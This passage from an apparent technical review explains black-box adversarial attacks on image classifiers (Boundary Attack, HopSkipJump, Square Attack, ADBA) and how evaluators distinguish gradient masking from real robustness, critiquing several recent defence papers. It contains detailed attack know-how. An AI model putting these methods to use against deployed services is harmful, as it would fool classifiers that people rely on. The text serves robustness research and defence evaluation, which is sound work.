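| MNIST | 2.2 × 10⁻³ | 3.6 × 10⁻³ | 1.28 |
| CIFAR-10 | 7.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 5.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.86 |
| VGG-19 (ImageNet) | 5.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.71 |
| ResNet-50 (ImageNet) | 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.67 |
| Inception-v3 (ImageNet) | 7.6 × 10⁻⁸ | 6.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.92 |

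The Boundary Attack, which uses only labels, found smaller changes than Carlini and Wagner's white-box attack on four of the five networks. This reflects the white-box attack's settings, which Brendel and colleagues had left at their defaults, more than the value of gradients, since an attacker with the weights can do everything that an attacker without them can. DeepFool, a white-box attack that treats the network as locally linear, found smaller changes than the Boundary Attack on all three ImageNet networks. When the attacker wanted a particular wrong class, the Boundary Attack's changes were between 5% and 32% longer than Carlini and Wagner's.

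On ResNet-50 the typical change was about 0.0003 per pixel value on a scale from 0 to 1, less than a tenth of one brightness level. Saving the image in an ordinary file would round most of it away, so the attack had continued well past the point where the change mattered to a human viewer or a deployed service.

The search also took many queries. On ResNet-50, averaged over 20 images, the Boundary Attack needed about 1.2 million forward passes per image, while Carlini and Wagner's attack needed 16,000 forward and 16,000 backward passes, and DeepFool needed 7 forward and 37 backward. At 10 milliseconds each, 1.2 million queries take over three hours. At Clarifai's 2018 price of $2.40 per 1,000 queries, they would cost $2,880 per image.

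But much of that effort goes into the last small reductions. In one example, Brendel and colleagues started from a photograph of a Dalmatian and moved it towards one of a tiger cat. After about 10,000 queries, people could see only the cat, while the network still classified the image as a Dalmatian.

They also attacked two Clarifai models, one that recognises over 500 brands and one that recognises over 10,000 celebrities, using only the name the service returned, not its confidence score. These models were harder to fool than the ImageNet networks. A few images, such as the Shell and SAP logos, needed changes about as small as those on ImageNet. Most scored between 10⁻³ and 10⁻², or about 8 to 25 brightness levels per pixel value, and some had slightly visible noise.

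### Distilled networks

Defensive distillation makes the gradient vanish without changing any label, so the Boundary Attack should work on a distilled network much as it does on an ordinary one. Brendel and colleagues tested this on one distilled network for MNIST and one for CIFAR-10. The fast gradient sign method failed on both. The Boundary Attack succeeded, with these scores:

| Data | Ordinary network | Distilled network | Increase in length |
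|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 3.6 × 10⁻³ | 4.2 × 10⁻³ | 8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 52% |

Brendel and colleagues called the sizes "fairly similar" and concluded that distillation does not significantly increase robustness. Their conclusion is fair for MNIST but questionable for CIFAR-10, where the squared score more than doubled, meaning the change became about one and a half times as long. Carlini and Wagner's attack on the logits had shown the same pattern, with increases of 25% on MNIST and 82% on CIFAR-10. The two attacks have little in common, so distillation probably moved the boundary of these CIFAR-10 networks outwards somewhat. Some of the difference could come from chance variation between training runs, because Brendel and colleagues compared only one network of each kind.

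The gain is still small. On CIFAR-10 it raises the typical change from 0.6 to 0.9 of a brightness level per pixel value, which nobody would see. The failure of the fast gradient sign method had suggested a far larger gain, but the Boundary Attack showed that most of that apparent gain came from gradient masking.

### HopSkipJump: using the rejected steps

The Boundary Attack learns nothing from a rejected step except to try again. Yet each rejection shows that one direction leads out of the misclassified region, and each acceptance shows that another leads further in. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, combined many such answers into an estimate of the direction in which the boundary faces. Let x be a point on the boundary, and let

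φ(x′) = +1 if the model misclassifies x′, and −1 otherwise

The attacker draws B random vectors u₁ to u_B of length 1, tests a point a small distance δ away along each, and averages:

v = (1/B) · Σᵢ φ(x + δ·uᵢ) · uᵢ

The attack adds the vectors that lead into the misclassified region and subtracts the others. Their components along the boundary tend to cancel, leaving a vector perpendicular to it. This vector points in the direction of the gradient of the margin between the highest-scoring wrong class and the right one. The gradient's length remains unknown, but the attack does not need it.

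In each round, the attacker first finds the boundary with a binary search along the line between the misclassified image and the original. The attacker then estimates v at that point and takes a long step along v into the misclassified region. The first step length tried in round t is the current distance divided by √t, and the attacker halves it until the model misclassifies the resulting image.

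In the two-dimensional example, the binary search moves the point from (1.2, 1.6) to (1, 1.33), at a distance of 1.67. Suppose the two random vectors are (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6). The first leads to a misclassified point, so the attack keeps it unchanged. The second leads to a correctly classified point, so the attack reverses it to (0.8, −0.6). Their average is (0.7, 0.1), which is close to the true perpendicular direction, (1, 0). A step of length 1.67 along the average ends at (2.65, 1.57), and the next binary search brings the point back to the boundary at (1, 0.59). This round reduces the distance from 1.67 to 1.16.

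In theory, the binary search can't stop exactly on the boundary. If δ is smaller than the remaining gap, every test point gets the same label and the average is meaningless. If δ is too large, the boundary curves within the sampled area. Chen and colleagues set δ to the distance from the original divided by the number of pixel values, and made the binary search correspondingly precise, which takes about 18 queries for a CIFAR-10 image and 26 for a 224 × 224 one. They also subtracted the mean φ from each φ value, which reduces the error when most of the test points fall on one side of the boundary.

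Labels carry less information than scores, but the loss is modest. Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*, calculated how well an estimate of this form agrees with the true gradient when the random vectors are perpendicular to each other. For B vectors in d dimensions, the average squared cosine is

(1/d) · [ (2/π)(B − 1) + 1 ]

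With exact slopes along B random vectors in d dimensions, the squared cosine between the estimated and true gradients would be B/d. Knowing only the signs of the slopes reduces it by about a third. For 100 vectors and the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, the cosine is about 0.14 with signs alone, compared with 0.18 for the score-based estimate.

The first round uses 100 random vectors, and the number then grows with √t, so 1,000 queries pay for only about five rounds. Even so, HopSkipJump made much better use of them than the Boundary Attack. Chen and colleagues measured these median ℓ2 distances from the original:

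| Images and goal | Boundary Attack, 1,000 queries | HopSkipJump, 1,000 queries | Boundary Attack, 20,000 queries | HopSkipJump, 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, any wrong class | 6.14 | 2.46 | 1.50 | 1.48 |
| CIFAR-10 (ResNet), any wrong class | 2.78 | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| ImageNet, any wrong class | 36.86 | 9.75 | 2.71 | 0.84 |
| ImageNet, a chosen class | 87.49 | 71.99 | 40.92 | 10.95 |

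The two attacks end up equal on MNIST, where the images are small and the walk has enough queries to converge. On ImageNet the gap is still wide after 20,000 queries, and reaching a chosen class remained difficult for both. Carlini and Wagner's white-box attack achieves a distance of 0.96 on that task, and HopSkipJump did not come close to this within the limit of 25,000 queries. Chen and colleagues suspected that starting from an arbitrary picture of the chosen class can trap the search in a poor local solution.

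### HopSkipJump on masked models

Chen and colleagues then ran the attack on MNIST classifiers with different defences and found that gradient masking had little effect on the number of queries needed. On a distilled network, with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, the attack succeeded on 86% of images after 1,000 queries and 99% after 50,000.

The second defence, region-based classification, classifies random points in a small cube around the image and returns the majority vote. HopSkipJump fooled it on 82% of images with 2,000 queries at the same budget, and with 10,000 to 50,000 queries it did about as well as a BPDA attack built for the defence. Because the vote can go either way near the boundary, noise affected a precise binary search and made the attack unstable, so HopSkipJump needed a coarser search. The Boundary Attack found no adversarial examples when limited to 1,000 queries.

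The adversarially trained network of Madry and colleagues resisted HopSkipJump, as it had resisted other attacks. With 50,000 queries, HopSkipJump succeeded on 11.0% of images, compared with 7.4% for an iterative gradient attack. The contrast with distillation is useful to an evaluator because the same label-only attack, with the same perturbation budget and number of queries, fooled the distilled network on 99% of images.

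A fourth model had no gradient anywhere. It turned each pixel black or white according to a threshold, then passed the result to a random forest, a collection of decision trees that vote. With the threshold at 0.1, HopSkipJump found adversarial examples within an ℓ2 distance of 3 for about 96% of images, using 1,000 queries. With the threshold at 0.5, it needed about 3,000 queries to reduce the median distance to 3, and 25,000 to succeed on 99% of images at that distance. The Boundary Attack's median distance was still 5 after 25,000 queries.

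Both models hide the gradient completely, so the difference between them must come from real robustness. Turning a black pixel white takes a change of 0.1 in one model and 0.5 in the other, depending on the threshold. Changing n pixels by c each produces a perturbation of ℓ2 length c√n, so within a distance of 3 the attacker can flip up to 36 black pixels when the threshold is 0.5. When it is 0.1, the limit would be 900 pixels, which is more than the image contains.

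HopSkipJump's success here is a little surprising. The boundary of such a model consists of flat faces, each of which depends on a single pixel crossing its threshold, so a test with a very small δ should detect only the nearest face. Chen and colleagues remarked that the "gradient direction" needs a different definition for such a model, and suggested one based on subgradients, which extend the idea of a slope to functions with corners. They did not develop this definition, so the evidence that the attack handles staircases is experimental.

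They also noted a limitation of all the label-only attacks then known, which must send queries from close to the boundary. A model that answers "unknown" when its confidence is low would widen the boundary into a band and could keep these attacks from working well.

### Square Attack: random search with scores

When the model returns scores, an attacker can tell whether a random step helped even if the label stayed the same. The search can therefore start at the original image and stay within the perturbation budget throughout. Rastrigin described the basic method in 1963: propose a random change, keep it if the objective improves, and otherwise discard it. In *Square Attack*, Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019) found a kind of random change that works unusually well against image classifiers.

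The attack tries to shrink the margin between the score of the correct class and the highest other score, and it succeeds when this margin falls below zero. For an ℓ∞ budget of ε, it first covers the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, raising or lowering each colour channel of each stripe by ε at random. In every later iteration, it picks a square at a random position and, for each colour channel, sets the change everywhere inside the square to either +ε or −ε. It sends the new image to the model and keeps the square if the margin has shrunk.

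The squares get smaller as the search goes on, so the attack makes large changes with few queries early on and refines the result later. On ImageNet, the first squares cover 5% of the image, or about 50 × 50 pixels in a 224 × 224 image. With 10,000 queries available, the attack halves the squares' area after 10 iterations, again after 50, and then at six later points, until each side is 3 pixels.

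Throughout the search, every pixel value differs from the original by the full budget, unless that would take it outside the valid brightness range. Successful ℓ∞ changes usually looked like this in earlier work, and the restriction reduces the search to a choice between + and − for each value.

The shape matters because convolutional networks start by passing small filters, often 3 × 3 pixels, over the image. A filter responds most strongly when the attacker controls all the pixels it covers. A 6 × 6 square contains 16 complete 3 × 3 windows, the most of any arrangement of 36 changed pixels. A 3 × 12 strip contains 10, and a single row of 36 contains none.

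Andriushchenko and colleagues measured the effect of each choice on ResNet-50 with a budget of 0.05. Changing scattered pixels, each with its own random sign, took 401 queries on average. Changing the same number of pixels in a square cut this to 153, and using one sign per colour channel within the square cut it to 73. Starting from random noise instead of stripes raised the average to 91.

With the same budget and a limit of 10,000 queries, the attack failed on 0.3% of images for Inception v3 and on none for ResNet-50 and VGG-16. It averaged 197, 73 and 31 queries, respectively. The median for VGG-16 was 1, so the opening stripes alone fooled the network on at least half of the images. The gradient-estimating attack from *Prior Convictions* averaged 957, 727 and 394 queries on the same networks and failed more often.

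An ℓ2 budget makes the search harder because it limits the total length of the change, so changing one pixel more leaves less for the others. The ℓ2 version therefore picks two windows, removes the change from one and uses the freed length in the other. With a budget of 5, it took 1,100 queries on average for Inception v3 and failed on 7.1% of images.

### Square Attack on masked models

The adversarially trained MNIST network of Madry and colleagues is robust to ℓ∞ changes, and its gradients are useful to an attacker who works within such a budget. Under an ℓ2 budget, though, the same network masks its gradients. Andriushchenko and colleagues measured its robust accuracy at three ℓ2 budgets, giving PGD 1 or 100 random starting points and Square Attack a single run of 10,000 queries:

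| ℓ2 budget | PGD, 1 start | PGD, 100 starts | SignHunter | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 79.6% | 59.8% | 95.9% | 16.7% |
| 2.5 | 69.2% | 36.0% | 94.9% | 2.4% |
| 3.0 | 57.6% | 12.7% | 93.8% | 0.6% |

SignHunter, another score-based attack, did worse than PGD with a single start. It searches only the corners of a small cube that fits inside the ℓ2 budget, so it never tries large changes to a few pixels. A gradient-free attack can therefore overestimate robustness as badly as one that follows a bad gradient.

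Two other masked defences were Clean Logit Pairing and Logit Squeezing, which train a network to keep its logits close together or small. Other researchers had already broken them with PGD, but only by restarting it up to 10,000 times per image. Square Attack used one run of 20,000 queries:

| Network and ℓ∞ budget | PGD, 1 start | PGD, many starts | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Logit Pairing, MNIST, 0.3 | 62.4% | 4.1% | 6.1% |
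| Logit Squeezing, MNIST, 0.3 | 70.6% | 5.0% | 2.6% |
| Clean Logit Pairing, CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 2.8% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Logit Squeezing, CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 27.0% | 1.7% | 7.2% |

PGD with many restarts did better than Square Attack on three of the four networks. But Square Attack came close without restarts, and it is unlikely to fail in the same cases as PGD, which also makes it useful against networks that are truly robust. With 50 restarts of 20,000 queries each, it reduced the accuracy of an MNIST network trained with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, to 92.58%. The best white-box attack at the time had reduced it to 93.33%. Later evaluators included Square Attack in a standard set of attacks called AutoAttack.

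Andriushchenko and colleagues described their attack as unaffected by gradient masking because it uses no local gradient information. This is true for shattered gradients. In the rounding example from the earlier sections, a change within the budget can push the pixel over the edge of a step, which changes the score even though the derivative is zero. But the search still needs scores that vary, and distillation can create a plateau in a network's probabilities. Unless a proposal happens to reach the edge of the plateau, it leaves the margin unchanged and the attack rejects it.

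Their convergence proof does not guarantee that the search escapes a plateau. It shows that a variant of the attack, applied to smooth functions, reaches a point where the gradient is close to zero, and on a plateau the starting point already meets that condition. The Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump avoid the problem because they start beyond the plateau, in the misclassified region, and follow the boundary where the label changes, which exists however flat the scores are on either side.

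### Comparing directions with fewer queries

Most later label-only attacks search for the best direction in which to leave the original image, rather than moving an image along the boundary. For a direction θ, let g(θ) be the distance from the original at which the label first changes. The attacker wants the θ with the smallest g(θ). In the two-dimensional example, g is 1.67 in the direction (0.6, 0.8) and 1 in the direction (1, 0).

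Finding g(θ) takes a binary search, which uses many queries if the attacker repeats it for every candidate. Checking whether a new direction is at least as good as the current one takes only one query. If g(θ) is 1.67, the attacker tests the new direction at that same distance, and a wrong label means it is at least as good. Rossi (2022), in *DeltaBound Attack*, built a random search on this comparison for attackers with at most 1,000 queries. It tests each candidate at slightly less than the best distance so far, so a single query shows whether the candidate improves on it by a set proportion. The attack runs a binary search only on candidates that do. On an undefended CIFAR-10 network, the best settings gave an average ℓ2 distance of 0.72 after 1,000 queries. Poor choices for how far to vary the direction raised it as high as 2.04. Rossi also tried the attack on other kinds of model, such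 as decision trees and naive Bayes, trained on a table of medical data, and reported consistently smaller changes than with HopSkipJump.

Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2024), in *ADBA*, went further and stopped computing the exact distance. Their attack, like Square Attack, changes every pixel value by the same amount and searches only over the signs of those changes. It divides the image into blocks, then makes one candidate by reversing the signs in one block and another by reversing the signs in the next. To find the better candidate, it tests both at the same distance. If only one fools the model, that one is better. If both do, it tries a shorter distance, and if neither does, it tries a longer one.

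The best distance to try follows from a short calculation. Let a be the probability that a candidate fools the model at the chosen distance, and treat the two candidates as independent. The probability that exactly one succeeds is

2a(1 − a)

This probability is highest at a = 1/2, where it equals 1/2. The attacker should therefore test at the median of the candidates' typical distances. Each test then settles the comparison half of the time, so a comparison takes two tests, or four queries, on average. In practice, it took between 3.4 and 3.9 queries. RayS, a 2020 attack with a similar search, uses a binary search of about 10 queries.

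Wang and colleagues tested six undefended ImageNet networks with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05 and a limit of 10,000 queries:

| Attack | Average queries | Images misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| ADBA, testing at the median | 198 to 686 | 99.3% to 100% |
| RayS | 470 to 1,244 | 98.8% to 100% |
| HopSkipJump | 589 to 1,891 | 12.7% to 29.5% |

The figures for HopSkipJump look too low. Wang and colleagues report that it fooled ResNet-50 within the ℓ∞ budget of 0.05 on 12.7% of images. But Chen and colleagues measured a median ℓ∞ change of 0.017 on a ResNet-50 after 5,000 queries, so well over half of their images were within that budget. The two teams used different trained weights, which may account for some of the gap. The rerun may also have used settings that did not suit the ℓ∞ norm. The comparison with RayS is more trustworthy because both attacks were designed for this norm and this kind of search.

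On Inception v3, ADBA needed 418 queries on average and Square Attack 197, at the same perturbation budget. An attacker who sees only labels now seems to need about twice as many queries as one who sees scores, at least for this network and when any wrong class will do. The Boundary Attack's 1.2 million forward passes are not comparable, because it searches for the smallest possible ℓ2 change, while ADBA stops as soon as it is within the budget.

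Xu and colleagues also improved attacks that estimate a gradient. They observed that earlier methods had focused on better estimates but still took plain gradient steps. Their attack adds momentum by using a running record of past steps to predict where the search is heading, then estimating the gradient of g at that predicted direction. A second version also uses gradients from substitute models. It tests those directions on the target together with random ones, so a poor substitute wastes a few queries but does not determine the result. They report that the attacks needed fewer queries than 13 earlier ones on ImageNet and CIFAR-10. Their proof of faster convergence relies on standard assumptions from optimisation theory, which may not hold for a boundary made of steps and corners, the kind a rounding defence produces.

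*Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) keeps the objective of RayS and, like RayS, accepts any wrong class. *GuidedRay* (2026) addresses the harder task of reaching a chosen class from labels alone. HopSkipJump had needed tens of thousands of queries per ImageNet image for this task.

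## How can an evaluator tell a hidden gradient from real robustness?

A model may have high robust accuracy under PGD either because it has few adversarial examples within the perturbation budget or because it has many that its gradient does not lead to. An evaluator can start to tell these cases apart by comparing the results of several attacks, since some combinations of results cannot occur if every attack works as it should.

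### Five warning signs

Athalye and colleagues listed five results that point to masked gradients, and the same logic explains them all. If one attacker can do everything that another can and more, the first attacker's best attack succeeds on at least as many images. When an experiment shows the reverse, the attack with more options has missed adversarial examples.

The most important sign of a hidden gradient is a black-box attack that beats a white-box one. An attacker who has the weights can always ignore them and run the black-box attack, so having the weights can't make the best available attack worse. Thermometer encoding showed this sign in its designers' own tests.

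An iterative attack should never do worse than a single-step one, because it could use the whole perturbation budget on its first step and stop. If it does worse, its search is probably stuck at a local optimum.

Two of the signs concern the budget. Every change allowed at a budget of 0.01 is also allowed at 0.02, so a larger budget should mean more successes. With no limit, an attack should succeed on every image. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) shows that an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5 is enough to turn any image into the same uniform grey. The model must give that grey image a single label, so with ten equally common classes it can be right at most 10% of the time.

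The last sign is that random sampling finds adversarial examples where a gradient-based attack finds none. A random change to thousands of pixels hardly moves the image in any useful direction, so a gradient that does worse than random sampling is a very poor guide. Athalye and colleagues suggested trying 100,000 or more random points within the budget. Carlini and colleagues recommended starting far from the image and moving closer each time a sample succeeds, using a few hundred thousand samples on each of about 100 images. Failing to find any adversarial examples this way is weak evidence of robustness, because if one point in a billion is adversarial, a million random draws have only about a 0.1% chance of hitting one.

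Athalye and colleagues warned that the five signs may not cover every case of masking. For example, PGD was far stronger than the single-step attack on Gomes's masked CIFAR-10 network, as it should be on an unmasked network, even though the single-step gradient was badly misleading.

The signs can also have causes other than masking. An attack with too few steps, an unsuitable step size or a programming error can do worse than a weaker attack even on a model with good gradients. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommended checking that an attack has converged, for example by doubling the number of steps to see whether it fools more images. They noted that at a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, white-box attacks usually converge within 100 to 1,000 steps, but that researchers have sometimes needed a million.

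### Winning proves more than losing

The 2019 guidelines advise evaluators to run at least one gradient-free attack and one that uses only labels, mainly to test for gradient masking. These attacks should almost always do worse than gradient-based ones, so a gradient-free attack that does better is strong evidence of masking.

Comparing PGD with a gradient-free attack can show that PGD overstates a model's robustness, but it can't show that PGD is accurate. If the gradient-free attack lowers accuracy further than PGD does, the gap is a lower bound on what Uesato and colleagues call the model's obscurity to PGD. Otherwise, the comparison gives no useful bound. For example, if PGD leaves 80% accuracy and the gradient-free attack leaves 85%, the model's true robust accuracy could be anywhere from 0% to 80%.

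Comparing the attacks image by image makes the test more sensitive. Suppose PGD succeeds on 50 of 100 images and a gradient-free attack succeeds on 40, including 8 on which PGD failed. PGD has the higher success rate, but it missed at least 8 adversarial examples. Carlini and colleagues advised evaluators to look for such images and find out why the white-box attack failed on them.

A gradient-free attack can fail on a masked model because it runs out of queries. Black-box attacks often take orders of magnitude more steps than white-box ones and can need over 100,000 queries. The feature that broke the gradient may also interfere with the attack. For example, Carlini and colleagues pointed out that thresholding a model's outputs can block ZOO, SPSA and NES, which all need scores that vary. They considered label-only attacks slower but harder to block by accident. In 2019, gradient-free attacks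 failed most often on randomised models.

A failed attack is more informative if the evaluator can show that it would have found a weakness had one existed. Carlini and colleagues recommended attacking a similar model without the defence, and testing any new attack on models already known to be broken. For a randomised defence, they suggested fixing the random numbers. If the attack still fails, it is probably not working correctly. If it succeeds, the evaluator can gradually restore the randomness and track the success rate.

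They did not intend their checklist to decide whether a defence works. They wrote that some completely ineffective defences probably satisfy every item, and that some of the strongest known defences do not satisfy them all.

### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein published AutoAttack in 2020 as a fixed set of four attacks that evaluators can run without tuning. Three of them use the gradient:

- APGD-CE is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size as it goes and maximises the cross-entropy loss.
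- APGD-DLR runs the same search on a different loss, the difference of logits ratio.
- FAB looks for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary, treating the network as locally linear at each step.

The fourth is Square Attack, the random search that uses scores.

The second loss addresses a specific kind of masking. If z_y is the correct class's logit and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits, the loss is

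DLR = −(z_y − maxᵢ≠ᵧ zᵢ) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

Multiplying every logit by the same number leaves this ratio unchanged. If the first class is correct, logits of 200, 0 and −100 give −200/300, or about −0.67, and logits of 2, 0 and −1 give the same value. Large logits like those in defensive distillation make the cross-entropy gradient round to zero, but their scale doesn't affect this loss.

A single mask could still make all three gradient-based attacks fail, which is a good reason to include Square Attack, since it doesn't use gradients. Carlini and colleagues had already warned that running several nearly identical attacks adds little.

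AutoAttack reports the worst case for each image. For N images and a set of attacks a, robust accuracy is

(1/N) · Σᵢ minₐ f(a(xᵢ))

where f is 1 if the model still classifies the attacked image correctly and 0 otherwise. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Suppose one attack fools images 1 to 4 out of ten, and another fools images 4 to 7. Each leaves an accuracy of 60%, but the worst case per image is 30%, because only images 8, 9 and 10 survive both. Reporting only the more successful attack would double the apparent robustness.

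AutoAttack does not adapt to the defence, and at least one later model misled it.

### SPSA on kernel machines

Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, used SPSA to check a claim that an older kind of classifier is naturally more robust than neural networks. A kernel machine scores an image x by comparing it with the training images x₁ to xₙ:

f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ · K(x, xᵢ)

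The kernel K measures similarity, and training sets the weights αᵢ. The Gaussian and Laplace kernels both decrease with distance, but at different rates. Random-feature classifiers approximate a kernel model with less computation by summing thousands of waves with random frequencies.

The main white-box attacks were ordinary PGD and APGD-CE. Yadav and colleagues then ran SPSA, which was weaker than PGD on every type of model except random-feature classifiers based on the Laplace kernel. The table shows robust accuracy for three of the models. KMNIST is a set of handwritten Japanese characters.

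| Model and images | ℓ∞ budget | PGD | SPSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine, Laplace kernel, KMNIST | 8/255 | 82.89% | 88.32% |
| The same | 40/255 | 11.37% | 69.24% |
| Random features, Gaussian kernel, Fashion-MNIST | 8/255 | 42.91% | 49.19% |
| The same | 40/255 | 0.00% | 0.17% |
| Random features, Laplace kernel, KMNIST | 8/255 | 84.62% | 30.12% |
| The same | 40/255 | 71.15% | 8.07% |

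PGD overestimated the last model's robustness by at least 54 points at 8/255, and Yadav and colleagues warned readers not to take the model's white-box results at face value. A plot of PGD accuracy against budget would have shown the problem less clearly, because the accuracy falls steadily as the budget grows and reaches 59.37% at 55/255, which is high but not impossible for simple black-and-white characters.

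Yadav and colleagues attributed the masking to the frequencies of the waves, which for the Laplace kernel come from a distribution that often produces very large values. Suppose a score contains a slow wave, sin(x), and a weak but fast one, 0.01·sin(1000x). The fast wave changes the score by at most 0.02, but its slope can reach 10, while the slow wave's slope never exceeds 1. The derivative therefore mostly follows the fast wave. A central difference with step h multiplies the slope of a wave of frequency w by sin(wh)/(wh). With h = 0.01, this leaves the slow wave almost unchanged and reduces the fast wave's slope to at most 0.54, so the estimate mostly follows the slow wave.

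SPSA's poor results on the other models are weaker evidence against gradient masking than they look, though Yadav and colleagues took them as confirmation. A gradient-free attack much weaker than PGD can detect only very severe masking. On the support vector machine at 40/255, SPSA left 69.24% accuracy and PGD left 11.37%, a gap of about 58 points. If masking had weakened PGD until it left 65%, SPSA would still have done worse, and the result would still have been read as a sign of no masking.

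This matters for the study's most surprising result, in which a kernel machine with a Gaussian kernel and ordinary training kept 73.4% accuracy on KMNIST at 40/255, while an adversarially trained convolutional network kept 28.0%. Part of the difference may be because the network was trained with a budget of only 8/255. Yadav and colleagues acknowledged that their main attacks were tuned for neural networks and might overestimate the robustness of kernel machines, though they thought this unlikely. All their attacks used cross-entropy, so testing with a logit-based loss or a label-only attack would be a useful further check.

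### Square Attack on a network that rescales its activations

*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used Square Attack in a similar argument. Its defence, A3, adds a small module near the end of an adversarially trained network. This module scales down the network's internal signals by different amounts, depending on their size and a learned mask. The designers made the mask differentiable to avoid obfuscated gradients.

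They checked A3 for gradient masking in three ways. Accuracy fell as they increased PGD from 1 to 200 steps and as they raised the perturbation budget from 2/255 to 64/255. When they ran AutoAttack's four components separately, Square Attack was the weakest. They concluded that A3 does not rely on gradient obfuscation.

These results rule out a completely useless gradient, but other figures in the paper suggest that the module does weaken PGD. Gonçalves and colleagues reported these robust accuracies for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255:

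| Network | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training alone | 47.51% | 44.28% |
| Trained with A3, module switched off at test time | 48.87% | 46.72% |
| Trained with A3, module on | 57.01% | 47.28% |

Switching the module on at test time raises accuracy by 8.1 points under PGD but by only 0.6 under AutoAttack. Most of the improvement that remains under AutoAttack comes from training with the module, since the network keeps that improvement when the module is off. Testing with PGD therefore makes the network with the module on look much more robust than it is.

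The choice of loss probably explains much of this. Carlini and Wagner's attack reduced the accuracy of the network with the module on to 52.33% in 30 steps, further than PGD did in 100, but PGD was slightly stronger against the network with adversarial training alone. Increasing PGD from 20 to 100 steps lowered accuracy on A3 by less than 2 points, so more steps would probably not close the gap.

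An evaluator could not have learned any of this from Square Attack's weakness. The gradient still carries useful information, so AutoAttack's white-box components could beat both ordinary PGD and Square Attack. An evaluator could also compute adversarial examples with the module off and transfer them to the network with it on. The mask's formula also contains random numbers. If the network draws new ones at test time, an evaluator should average the gradient over them, and Square Attack's scores would be noisy too.

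### A malware detector and a few thousand queries

*Efficient Adversarial Malware Defense via Trust-Based Raw Override and Confidence-Adaptive Bit-Depth Reduction* (Chaudhary and Doppalpudi, 2025) relied more heavily on gradient-free attacks. Its classifier uses 2,381 measurements of a Windows program, such as its file size and the libraries it uses, to decide whether the program is malicious. The defence estimates the classifier's uncertainty by running it ten times while randomly switching off neurons. If the uncertainty is high, the defence rounds the measurements more coarsely and gives more weight to a second classifier. This combination of rounding and randomness can hinder both gradient-based and gradient-free attacks.

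They reported these success rates against the defended classifier:

| Attack | Success rate | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner's attack | 37.2% | Not stated |
| PGD | 35.2% | 20 steps |
| BPDA with EOT | 31.5% | 50 queries |
| Square Attack | 24.3% | 5,000 queries |
| HopSkipJump | 18.7% | 3,000 queries |

Chaudhary and Doppalpudi interpret the similar rates as a sign of "genuine robustness rather than gradient masking". The black-box attacks were weaker than the white-box ones, as they should be, but both black-box attacks had too few queries. HopSkipJump had needed up to 25,000 queries against the random forest with black-and-white pixels.

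The reported averages suggest that longer runs would have succeeded more often. Square Attack used 2,847 queries on average. This figure probably covers only successful runs, because if every failed run had used the full limit of 5,000 queries, the failures alone would have brought the average over all programs to at least 3,785. If so, successful runs used more than half of the limit on average.

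Five thousand queries would be plenty for Square Attack on an ordinary image classifier, but the square patches it changes are designed for convolutional networks. This classifier has no convolutions, and its input is a list of program measurements with no blocks of neighbouring pixels. Running both attacks on the undefended classifier with the same limits would show how much of their failure was due to the defence.

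The adaptive attack is the more worrying result. BPDA with EOT was designed to get around the rounding and the randomness, but it did worse than both the Carlini and Wagner attack and 20 steps of PGD. An attacker who knows the defence can also run either of those attacks, so the best adaptive attack must succeed at least 37.2% of the time under the same constraints. The comparison isn't exact, because the attacks may have used different budgets. Still, 50 queries is a low limit for BPDA, which often needs more steps than an attack with exact gradients.

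### Measuring masking by degree

PGD was wrong by 54 points in the kernel result and by about 10 in the A3 result, a difference that a yes-or-no verdict would hide. Obscurity instead gives a number, which for the Laplace random-feature classifier was at least 54.5 points at 8/255 and at least 63 at 40/255.

A stronger attack usually finds a few more adversarial examples even on a network without masking, so an evaluator needs a baseline. AutoAttack lowered accuracy by 3.2 points more than PGD on the network with adversarial training alone, and by 9.7 points more on the network with A3. By this measure, A3 added about 6.5 points of obscurity. An evaluator can also count the images on which only a gradient-free attack fools the network.

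Other measures examine the gradient itself. Tramèr and colleagues used the cosine between a single gradient step and the change found by a multi-step attack. Gomes proposed several metrics that take less computation than a strong attack and allow comparisons between models. These can show an evaluator which models to examine more closely, but a poor score does not show how many adversarial examples gradient-based attacks are missing. Comparing directions also requires a change known to raise the loss, which the evaluator lacks if every attack on the model has failed.

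## Which recent defences hid their gradients, and what exposed them?

AutoAttack runs the same attacks on every defence, so its results are comparable, but nobody has checked whether the attacks suit each defence. In three recent cases, standard tests overstated robust accuracy by tens of percentage points. The cause was a small trained network in front of the classifier in the first case, the rule that combined several predictions in the second, and the code that evaluators had written to compute the gradient in the third.

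### A front end that barely changes the image

Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024), in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, studied a masked model to find out where AutoAttack fails, and did not recommend it as a defence. They placed a denoising network in front of an ordinary trained classifier. The denoiser has a skip connection, which carries the input straight to the output, so its layers only compute a correction r(x):

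f(x) = x + r(x)

The usual design checks did not suggest that this defence hid its gradients. Every operation in it is differentiable, and engineers add skip connections because they help gradients pass through deep networks.

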